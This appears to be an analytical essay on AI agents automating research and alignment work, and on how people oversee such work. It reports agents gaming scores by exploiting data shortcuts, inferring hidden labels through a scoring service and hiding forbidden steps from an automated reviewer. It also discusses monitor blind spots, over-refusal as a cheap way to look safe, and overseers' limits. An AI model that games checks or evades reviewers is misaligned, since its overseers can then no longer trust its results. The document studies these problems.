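Giving the agents more time might not have changed much. The original researchers worked for months and used far more computing power, but the agents answered only one question from each paper and left much of their budget unused. However, the design may have pushed the agents towards negative results, because it required a paper and gave them no way to report that they had found nothing worth publishing. A researcher could have dropped the project.

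### Single requests in an unfinished project

Researchers often ask an agent to fix a script or add a table, but they rarely hand it an entire project. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 tasks built from such requests, taken from recorded sessions in which researchers worked with agents on their own projects. The agent receives the request, a summary of earlier instructions that still apply, and the project's files as they were when the request was made, including outdated drafts and failed attempts. A hidden checklist, averaging about 16 items, covers what the researcher asked for and what a competent colleague would have inferred.

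One task is to repair a training run that has stopped. Two agents got the training going again, but only one passed all 20 items. The other had changed how the program handled coordinates and measured errors, so the program no longer followed the method in the reference paper in the project's files. Both agents would have passed a test that only checked whether the program ran.

The main score is the percentage of tasks on which an agent passes the whole checklist. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 66.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56.9%. The other five models, versions of DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen, scored 40% or less. Designing experiments and running them were among the three hardest kinds of work for every model.

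One of those five, Qwen3.8-Max, had scored 93.0% on PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades code without running it. Scoring rules explain part of the gap between that score and its lower ARE-bench result. Code-Dev gives partial credit, while ARE-bench fails a task if the agent misses a single item. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 16 items, independently of the others, would complete only 44% of tasks. With a 97% chance, it would complete 61%.

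When Lin and colleagues rescored three of the models using only the items about the requested output and general good practice, all three passed about 69% of tasks. Adding the items that depend on earlier decisions or on the project's files lowered the pass rate to 40.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 31.6% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 28.4% for Kimi K3. Some fall was inevitable, because adding items can only make a checklist harder to pass. The gap between the models is more informative, since they scored about the same on the shorter list but as much as 11.6 points apart on the full one. A benchmark in which every task starts from a clean folder would not have shown that difference.

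### Newer models and follow-ups

Stronger models have appeared since most of these tests were run. None of the studies that assigned whole projects included Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4 models, and the newest model in the shadow evaluations was GPT-5.6 Sol. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat these evaluations on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but all three already have successors.

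Some of the evidence that Kirgis and colleagues cited is already out of date. They pointed to a complex board game that models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 hadn't got better at after 30 tries, even though they could keep notes on what they had learned. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that two Gemini 4 models and Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten games. Getting better at a game with clear results is easier than noticing that a research project has gone wrong, but failure to improve with practice was one of the weaknesses that seemed to explain why the agents didn't change course.

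Other recent results are mixed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their organization's work, which ranges from graphic design to planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 65% on average. In February, AI had failed every task when a colleague tried to automate his own job. In November, the FrontierML benchmark gave agents 12 hours on each of 25 machine-learning problems and left them to devise both the experiments and the measure of success. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that all five models fell short of the target.

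Into the Unknown gives the clearest sign of how fast this could change. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the integrity check on six papers, and GPT-6 Astra, released only months later, passed it on 11. The models improved much less at meeting the scientists' conditions, from three near-successes to four. Repeating the shadow evaluations with current models would show whether their judgment about data, dead ends and finished work is improving as slowly, but a reliable answer would require many more than two questions.

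## Alignment research turned into scored tasks

Agents have done worst on open questions, where they have no score to improve. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship program took problems from alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and turned them into scored tasks. In two studies, the agents easily outscored human researchers. But someone first had to decide what the score would measure, and that was a large part of the research.

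### A weak teacher and a strong student

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which answers are better. This could stop working if models produce work that people can't judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, proposed a way to study this problem before it arises. In *weak-to-strong supervision*, a weaker model takes the human's place, and a strong model learns a task using only the weaker model's judgments.

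The experiment takes three rounds of training. First, a small model learns the task from correct answers and becomes the teacher. The teacher then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model, the student, learns from those labels. Finally, another copy of the larger model learns from correct answers, which shows how well it can do with perfect teaching. This result is the ceiling. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

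PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 64.6% has recovered 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.23. A student that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. If the student does worse than its teacher, the PGR is negative.

PGR doesn't show how large the gap was, and a small gap makes it unreliable. An error of one point in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.05 if the gap is 20 points, but by 0.5 if the gap is two points.

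A student model can outperform its teacher because it already has many abilities from its original training, and even flawed labels can draw out the relevant ones. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks between the weaker model's performance and what GPT-4 achieves with correct labels. Reinforcing the student's own confident predictions during training raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

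PGR can score any method, so the problem can be graded by outcome. But it requires correct answers, both to train the ceiling model and to score the student. People supervising a superhuman model wouldn't have them. Burns and colleagues also warn that a future model may be very good at predicting what people will say, so it could learn to imitate human mistakes more easily than today's students imitate a small model's. A high PGR therefore shows that a method works in the experiment, but concluding that it would also work for supervising a superhuman model requires a further argument.

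### Nine agents and five days

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The student had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and the student had 4 billion. The researchers chose this pair because the gap between the models was large and each training run took less than two hours.

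Each agent worked in a separate computing environment, with code for training models and the researchers' versions of earlier methods. It could try any idea. To test one, it sent the student's predictions to a scoring service, which held the correct answers and returned the PGR. The agents also posted their findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code.

Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

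One of the agents' simpler methods trained the student on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then trained it more gently on all of them, so that it would keep what it had learned from the cleaner labels. Its PGR was 0.68. A more elaborate method, which estimated how often the teacher was wrong on different kinds of examples and used the strong model's own predictions to correct the labels, reached 0.78.

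The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as examining the model's internal workings or changing how much weight each example received. Agents without these directions soon settled on a few similar ideas and ended at less than three times the human score, compared with more than four times for agents that had them. But detailed instructions that prescribed a fixed sequence of steps did harm, because agents rushed into full experiments instead of first running a small test of an idea's main assumption.

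### What the 0.97 stood for

The human score is a weak standard. The two researchers tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. At eight hours a day for seven days, the two researchers would also have worked only 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The result is good evidence that agents can search for methods cheaply, but not much evidence on whether they are better researchers per hour of work.

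The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, they were choosing their methods using the same test data that produced the final score. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same model many times with different random settings, picked the version that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high.

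Some agents gamed the score more directly. They exploited accidental patterns in the data that gave away the right answers, and used the scoring service to work out some of the hidden labels. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, even though they had worked hard to make the data difficult to exploit. The agents found new tricks after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very low, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

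The usual test for this kind of shortcut is to try the method on data from a different source. This didn't work for the maths and coding datasets, because the new data contained the same patterns and methods that relied on shortcuts still did well. The researchers therefore had the agents develop their methods on the chat data, which was harder to exploit, and kept maths and coding for checking the results.

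For that check, they applied two of the agents' best methods to judging whether maths solutions and computer programs were correct. They allowed themselves to adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on code, about double the human result. The other recovered 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It depended heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

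The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data on which answers people prefer. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but this seems to be a mistake, in which case the trial didn't test the method behind the 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* goes too far in describing the agents' results as having vanished in production, because the researchers tried only one method there.

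Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the strong model's weak preferences on Anthropic's data, where it barely favoured one answer over the other. The method needs clear preferences to correct the teacher's labels. They suspect they elicited the preferences badly, since the model had to choose between A and B without reasoning first. This explanation is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

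They also give a more general explanation. Agents tend to find methods that exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, and these methods work elsewhere only if the same features are present. The agents were scored on one pair of models and one dataset, so they had no reason to consider this, though a researcher who wanted a widely useful method might have considered it from the start.

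### Ten failures with existing tests

A second study, in August 2026, was closer to developers' everyday work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in small open models. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, and tested each one by training a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

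Three to five public benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the room for improvement a method had used:

share of gap closed = (trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

This resembles PGR, but the top of the scale is a perfect score instead of a level that a real model has reached. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalizes a method for doing poorly on any of them. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another, the ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its total is zero.

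| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96 |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67 |
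| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57 |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain a needless advantage | 41 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth | 26 |

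The percentages don't show which faults are easiest to fix, because the benchmarks differ and the researchers used five different models.

The agents had fewer ways to game this score than in April because they submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions and never saw the test questions. For each fault, the researchers also withheld one benchmark entirely. The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark for all ten faults. The selected methods also worked for training models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

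The researchers then ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario and talks with another to test whether it misbehaves. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every fault. Nobody had used Petri scores to choose these methods, so these results are better evidence of a real change in behaviour than the benchmark scores are.

However, the audits also suggest that an agent that kept raising its benchmark score may not have been making the model much safer. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard for two of the faults, rating misbehaviour from 1 to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the figures were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Most or all of the improvement had come by the middle of the leaderboard, though four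 methods for each fault are too few to show whether progress had stopped or only slowed.

Some of the methods probably also made models worse at following instructions. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. Yet the score for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. These methods passed because the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. If the methods had no real effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall independently, all ten would fall about one time in a thousand. The ten results aren't independent, since they use the same questions and some share a base model, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to chance.

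Anthropic says in its summary that the fixes didn't degrade capabilities. The online version of the study makes the weaker claim that the fixes largely preserved capabilities, and it now has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*.

### An uneven comparison with people

The researchers also paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten faults, with up to eight hours per idea. On deception, the agents' best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, according to Anthropic, while proposals from six researchers closed an average of 20%.

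The two figures measure different things. The 85% is an average of the best result from each run, in which the agents tried around 150 methods and saw how each one scored. The 20% is an average over methods that people proposed without being able to test them. Picking the highest of around 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result.

The gap is much smaller when the agents' best method is compared with the best human proposal. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' method performed 20% better. For three of the seven faults, no human proposal both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities. One trial run might have revealed the problem. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison either, but they see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

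Each agent's use of Claude cost about $4 an hour, not counting the graphics processors, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. A fairer test of skill would let people run experiments too, or compare people's proposals with the agents' first attempts.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas helped the agents. They started 30 runs with a human proposal and 30 without, and the results were similar. Giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may no longer need guidance from experienced researchers.

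This seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting directions helped a lot. The difference may be because the faults in the August study are well known and the agents began by reviewing published methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When a good method is already published, a person's suggestion may add little. The experiment also tested only guidance about which method to use. People had already decided which faults to fix and how to measure them.

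### Training a stronger model

In the main experiments, a strong model improved much weaker ones. Developers may eventually want the reverse, where today's model helps align its more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version had gone through some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process.

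In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on Petri audits covering all ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through the full process, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 needed about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic says made it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's own procedure.

That comparison favors Sonnet 5, which optimized for these audits, whereas Anthropic's process has to produce a model that behaves well in many situations the audits don't cover. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would persist after further training on other tasks. Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than the model it was training, scoring 156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The experiment therefore shows that a model can quickly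 find useful training data for a slightly stronger one when it has a good measure of success, but not what would happen with a much larger difference in ability.

### Cheating in August

After the main runs, a monitor based on Opus 4.8 read 1,601 agent transcripts and flagged 39 of them (2.4%) for suspected cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to hide a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. Some transcripts fell into more than one group. None of the 39 produced a winning method.

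The low rate is encouraging, but the monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it might have missed tricks that the model doesn't classify as cheating. Chen and colleagues also note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The rate can't be compared with April's, because Wen and colleagues described the tricks they found but didn't count them.

### What people decided before the agents began

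Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations, meaning measures on which agents can improve their scores without overfitting. The August study gives this some support, since ideas were easy to generate, human suggestions didn't improve them, and the choice of measure greatly affected what the agents produced.

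In one experiment, agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on another the agents hadn't seen, but only 2% on a third, and it made the model worse on a fourth. In a larger experiment with jailbreaks, three teams each improved results on their own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero.

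In another example, 12 agents spent a week trying to fix ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring submission got 48 points out of 100, but the researchers rejected it because its model failed a check for refusing harmless requests. They had added the check because refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe. The best submission they accepted scored 22.

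Designing an evaluation involves much more than writing test questions. Both studies depended on a series of human decisions.

| Decision | April study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| What to work on | Weak models teaching strong ones, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI | Ten widely studied faults that already had benchmarks |
| What counts as success | PGR | Share of the gap closed on several benchmarks at once |
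| Which models to use | A pair with a large gap and short training times | Small models with plenty of room to improve |
| Which data to trust | Three datasets, after removing shortcuts the researchers knew about | Benchmarks whose questions and answers the researchers had checked by hand |
| What a method may not do | Use the hidden answers | Copy a stronger model, use benchmark data, or clearly harm general abilities |
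| How to check the result | Try two methods on new datasets and one in production | Use a withheld benchmark, larger models and Petri |

Several of these decisions made success more likely. In August, for example, the researchers used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9. A model that scored lower might lack the ability altogether, and one that scored higher would have little room to improve. This rule was sensible for an experiment about whether agents can fix known faults, but it meant that people had already done one of the hardest parts of choosing a research question, which is finding problems that are neither too easy nor hopeless. Anthropic acknowledges that the April problem was also unusually well suited to automation.

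Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call tasks *crisp* if they have clear criteria for success and *fuzzy* if they don't. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Chen and colleagues reply that their setting is comparatively safe, because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a fix works. This is true of each individual score, but people still had to decide that the benchmarks measured deception well enough, and they could have been wrong.

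No benchmark can settle that question. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, developers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does. They have to rely on substitutes such as audits and honesty tests, then judge what the results imply about real use and how independent those results are. In the August study, Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed the code, ran the audits and scored them. If these models share a blind spot, several results that seem to confirm one another could all be wrong for the same reason.

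Anthropic also suggests that running many experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. That worked here because each trial took minutes or hours and returned a score. Chen and colleagues expect some serious faults to appear only after an agent has been working for days, which would make it impractical to test hundreds of possible fixes. Other faults are so new or rare that no benchmark exists, and someone has to notice them before an agent can start work. For problems like these, both measurement and good ideas about what to try remain bottlenecks.

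People could eventually let agents design the measures too. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start proposing their own, and warn that a flaw in one would affect all the research that relies on it. In April, careful researchers built maths and coding tests with flaws they discovered only because they caught the agents exploiting them. If they had missed this, the inflated scores would have looked like progress in alignment.

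## What scored tasks can teach about overseeing research

In the April study, the researchers disqualified the entries they caught gaming the score, but they couldn't be sure they had caught them all. An *oversight experiment* measures how much an overseer misses by comparing the overseer's verdicts on an agent's work with the ground truth. Experimenters choose an overseer with limited skill or information to simulate a future in which AI systems do research that their overseers couldn't have done themselves.

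### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed a way to run such experiments with existing models. The experimenter picks a task that the model could do better than one group of people but worse than another. For example, a language model may know more medicine than most people but less than doctors. The non-doctors then have to get advice from the model that is as good as doctors would give, without doctors' help. Cotra calls this *sandwiching* because the model's ability is between the two groups'.

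*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes sandwiching as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model until they are convinced it does the task well, and then experts check whether they were right. In the outer loop, researchers change the supervision method and start again. They want a method reliable enough that non-experts succeed on their first attempt, because nobody will be able to correct their mistakes once a model is better than every expert.

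Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with a chatbot, using multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of the experts. Some questions came from specialized exams. Others were about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each, so they had to rely on the chatbot.

| | Exam questions (% correct) | Story questions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57 | 49 |
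| Chatbot alone, best method | 66 | 67 |
| People with the chatbot | 75 | 77 |
| Four people with the chatbot, weighted vote | 78 | 86 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90 | 94 |

People using the chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone, but they became overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy did. When the weighted vote was as confident as the scale allowed (99%), the answer was right only 81% of the time. An overseer who is wrong about a fifth of the time when almost certain can't safely make the final decisions about a dangerous system.

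The experiment was also easier than real oversight. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. On each of the two tasks, Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five participants for doing better alone than the chatbot did.

### A worked example

Scored research tasks can be used to test the oversight of long pieces of work. Suppose an agent spends 24 hours on the taxi-fare competition and reports that its model will have a typical error of $3 on new trips. The experimenter decides beforehand that the claim holds if the error on the hidden test trips is no more than $3.30. The overseer then has two hours to decide whether the claim holds, using the agent's report and trajectory but not the test score.

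The overseer might notice that the agent tried 60 models on the same small set of trips and reported the lowest error, or that it removed trips with unusual fares before measuring the error. Either could make the reported error of $3 too low. The overseer might also reject a sound result because the code is messy.

The experimenter needs many such reports, some sound and some not. Suppose the claim fails in 30 of 100 reports. An overseer who approved everything would be right 70% of the time, so accuracy alone is a poor measure. Suppose instead that the overseer rejects 40 reports, including 24 of the 30 bad ones. Recall is 24/30, or 80%, and precision is 24/40, or 60%. Six of the 60 approved reports are bad, and the experimenter can test whether giving the overseer more time or an AI assistant reduces that number.

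For a replication, the overseer would similarly read the agent's report without the rubric and say whether the results support the paper's claim. The experimenter would then compare that answer with experts' marks. Starace and colleagues made a similar comparison in *JudgeEval*, but their LLM judge had the rubric.

Experiments like these test whether an overseer can find errors, unsupported claims and faulty experiments, but they can't test the overseer on decisions that the task's designer has already made.

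| What the overseer has to decide | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Is the reported result accurate? | The hidden test score |
| Did the agent run the experiments it describes? | The logs and a clean re-run |
| Does a flaw in the experiment undermine the claim? | An expert's marks, or an error the experimenter planted |
| Was this the right kind of evidence? | No answer in the task, because the designer chose the metric |
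| Did the question matter? | No answer in the task, because the designer chose the question |
| Should the agent have dropped the project? | No answer in the task, because dropping it earns nothing |

An experimenter could test a small part of an overseer's ability to decide when to give up on a question. Halfway through a run, the overseer could predict whether the remaining time will improve the score, and the rest of the run would show whether the prediction was right. This would test whether the overseer knows when to stop improving a model, which is a much easier decision.

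### Experiments on AI-written research

Some recent experiments come close to this design. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that saves a record of every analysis and lets scientists choose the next hypothesis between rounds. They inserted errors into the system's claims, so they knew which were false. An *audit agent*, an AI system that can search the full record and re-run analyses, found the corrupted claims with an F1 score of 96.5%. In a separate study, people who could use an audit agent reported the inserted errors at nine times the rate of people who had only the paper and code.

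This is a very large effect, but the group with an AI assistant also had access, through it, to records that the other group lacked. A third group with the records but no assistant would show how much each contributed. Inserted errors may also be unusually easy to find, because a corrupted claim contradicts a record that is otherwise correct. If the agent had made an honest mistake in its analysis, the record and the paper would agree. But the audit agents also found a real fault, a round in which the research system had gained access to test data while developing a model. The researchers restored an earlier checkpoint, blocked the access and repeated the affected work.

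Other evidence suggests that access to logs and code matters. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested how well a language model could detect *data leakage*, in which information from the test data gets into training. Given only the finished paper, the model flagged 47% of the cases with leakage and 56% of those without, so its verdicts were no help in finding leakage. Given the logs and code as well, it flagged 83% of the cases with leakage and 22% of those without.

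The model also looked for papers that tested several methods and reported only the most favourable results. Given the logs and code, it caught 67% of these papers and wrongly flagged 27% of the others. If one paper in ten had this fault, nearly four-fifths of the flagged papers would not have it, and someone would have to check every flagged paper.

AI reviewers seem better at checking facts than at judging a contribution. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reviewers did well at fact-checking and covering the literature but struggled to assess new methods and theoretical contributions. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect points than the top-rated human reviewer, although their correct points were more often significant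 and well supported.

The same study found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their points, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. A second AI reviewer is therefore likely to add fewer new objections than a second person would.

A reviewer's opinion of whether a question was worth asking is even harder to check. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop standard but below main-conference standard, with low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody had calibrated these reviewers against human decisions, so the low marks could reflect weaknesses in the papers or in the reviewers' judgment. A hidden test score couldn't have settled this, because the doubt was about the choice of question.

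### What a rubric leaves to the overseer

PaperBench shows how much oversight can happen before anyone sees the agent's work. An instruction to replicate a paper doesn't specify which results matter or how closely the replication must match them. Starace and colleagues describe the rubric, written with help from the original paper's authors, as a way to specify the task.

Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid. Suppose a submission earns 80% for its methods and 10% for its results. It scores 57% if methods count twice as much as results, and 33% if results count twice as much as methods. Both weightings are reasonable ways to mark a replication, so the ground truth in this kind of oversight experiment depends partly on the preferences of whoever wrote the rubric.

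Once the rubric exists, the overseer has much less to decide. Checking whether the code implements a particular step or whether a table supports a particular finding can still be difficult, but the authors have already decided which steps and findings to check, and they knew how the research had turned out. In open-ended research, nobody knows that at the start. An overseer can write a rubric afterwards, but then the marks depend on the overseer's own view of what mattered.

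Starace and colleagues found that in early 2025, models such as o1 were excellent at helping people understand a paper but couldn't write a reliable rubric from start to finish. People also found it hard to review and correct the rubrics that models wrote.

Starace and colleagues point out that a better judge can work from a less detailed rubric. PaperBench divides each paper into hundreds of small items partly because its judge can't reliably assess larger ones. A perfect judge might need only the top item, which is whether the submission has reproduced the paper's main contributions. It would then have to decide how much each part of the paper matters, which the authors decide now.

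An experimenter could have an LLM judge grade the same submissions with the full rubric, with only its top few levels, and with only the top item, then compare each set of scores with the experts' marks. If accuracy fell sharply as the rubric shrank, the judge had been relying on the authors' decisions in the rubric, and its score on *JudgeEval* would be weak evidence of how it would perform without them. The experimenter could also ask two authors of the same paper to write separate rubrics, because disagreement between them would limit how well any judge could do.

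Even when a paper's faults are listed correctly, someone still has to decide how serious they are. In one of the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent conceded in its final review of its own paper that a negative result with six hand-designed statistics didn't establish the paper's broader conclusion. The human reviewer made essentially the same criticism and rejected the paper. The agent would have passed a rubric that only required the paper to acknowledge its main limitation.

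### Judged novelty and measured performance

Overseers of open-ended research often have to judge an idea before anyone can measure its value. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) compares such judgments with measured results. It uses seven competitions from machine-learning conferences, on problems such as predicting rainfall from satellite data and making a model forget some of what it has learned. Agents had to devise and implement a new method, and the benchmark scored it on hidden test data. OpenAI's o1 then explained the idea behind each solution and rated it from 1 to 5 on innovativeness and four other qualities, including validity and rigour.

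The rank correlation between o1's ratings of innovativeness and measured performance was −0.06, so those ratings gave almost no indication of which solutions worked. The correlations for the other qualities were also weak, and it made little difference whether o1 could see the code. Although the best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between a baseline method and the top human entry, o1 often rated the agents' solutions favourably.

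These results don't show that o1's novelty ratings were wrong. Many new ideas fail, so even accurate ratings of novelty might not predict performance. The score also depends on how well the agent carries out its idea. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ideas from leading papers and top competitors, it closed 3.5% of the gap on average, compared with 5.4% without them. If an agent can't use good ideas well, a judge who recognizes them won't be able to predict its score.

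A better test would have several capable agents implement each idea and compare the best result with the rating. Human experts should also rate the ideas, because nobody knows whether they would have predicted the results better than o1. The models are also old, and seven competitions are a small sample. Still, the study shows that a favourable opinion from an LLM judge is a poor substitute for a measurement, and in open-ended research there may be no measurement to correct it.

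### How people evaluate different kinds of research

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In one kind, *number-go-up* research, people mainly check whether a metric has improved. This kind includes most MLE-bench tasks and the studies in which agents raised PGR or fixed known faults in models.

In what Carlsmith calls *normal science*, people ask whether an experiment was informative, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what the hypothesis predicts. They can disagree, but further experiments or mathematical checks can show who was right. A lot of alignment research is like this. For example, researchers have trained models to write insecure code and then tested whether the models misbehave in other situations.

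*Conceptual research* has no such check at the time people need to evaluate it, so they can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and predictions about the distant future. In alignment, conceptual research includes working out how an AI system might become dangerous and judging whether all the evidence about a system makes a convincing case that it is safe.

The division doesn't depend on how much original thought the research takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because other physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

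Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating normal science, since people have a good record of evaluating work in fields such as physics and biology. The shadow evaluations fit this view. The agents' research was poor, but the reviewers recognized its faults and were confident in their verdicts. Research that nobody has done yet is harder to judge. In *TASTE*, before discussing the proposals, safety researchers agreed about them hardly more often than chance.

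### The case that success will extend

Carlsmith argues that automating the research people can evaluate would help them evaluate the rest. Agents that were good at empirical work could run huge numbers of oversight experiments. For instance, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. They could also test whether physicists who don't know string theory can use an AI model to reproduce recent string theory results that weren't in the model's training data.

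People could also study how a model's behaviour carries over from easy problems to hard ones. If they can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results would give them some reason to trust it at level 3. Carlsmith calls this *process-focused* evaluation because it assesses whether the system that produced an answer is trustworthy, rather than the answer itself, as *output-focused* evaluation does.

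Cotra makes a related argument about sandwiching. If a supervision method works in several fields and for people at several skill levels, without using anything the experts know, she sees no particular reason for it to fail when a model goes from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better.

Commercial demand is another reason for optimism. Companies that want AI to do biology or plan a business strategy need to evaluate work that has no simple score, so they will invest in the same methods. But Carlsmith warns that this investment may come too late for alignment, because AI companies might automate their own capabilities research first. A company can usually try again after misjudging an ordinary research result, but it may not get a second chance after misjudging a dangerous system.

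### The case that it won't, and the replies

Bowkis and colleagues object that people can't confirm that success has carried over to a task they can't evaluate. A company might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design better ones. If the existing tests are poor measures of honesty, the model could predict their results perfectly and still design bad tests. In Carlsmith's example, good results at level 2 are evidence about level 3 only if level 3 doesn't require something different.

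Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that models' success at tasks such as writing is a good precedent for research. Writing has no clear scoring rule, but people can reliably recognize good writing, so their feedback is useful for training. When people's judgments are systematically wrong, training on their feedback teaches a model to produce work that appears correct, because it removes only the errors reviewers notice. They acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, so an overseer's record with current agents may be a poor guide to their performance with later ones.

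AI systems may also make mistakes that no human researcher would. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the filename of a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal). A model that could see the filename would know what the test was for. A reviewer used to human mistakes might not think to check filenames.

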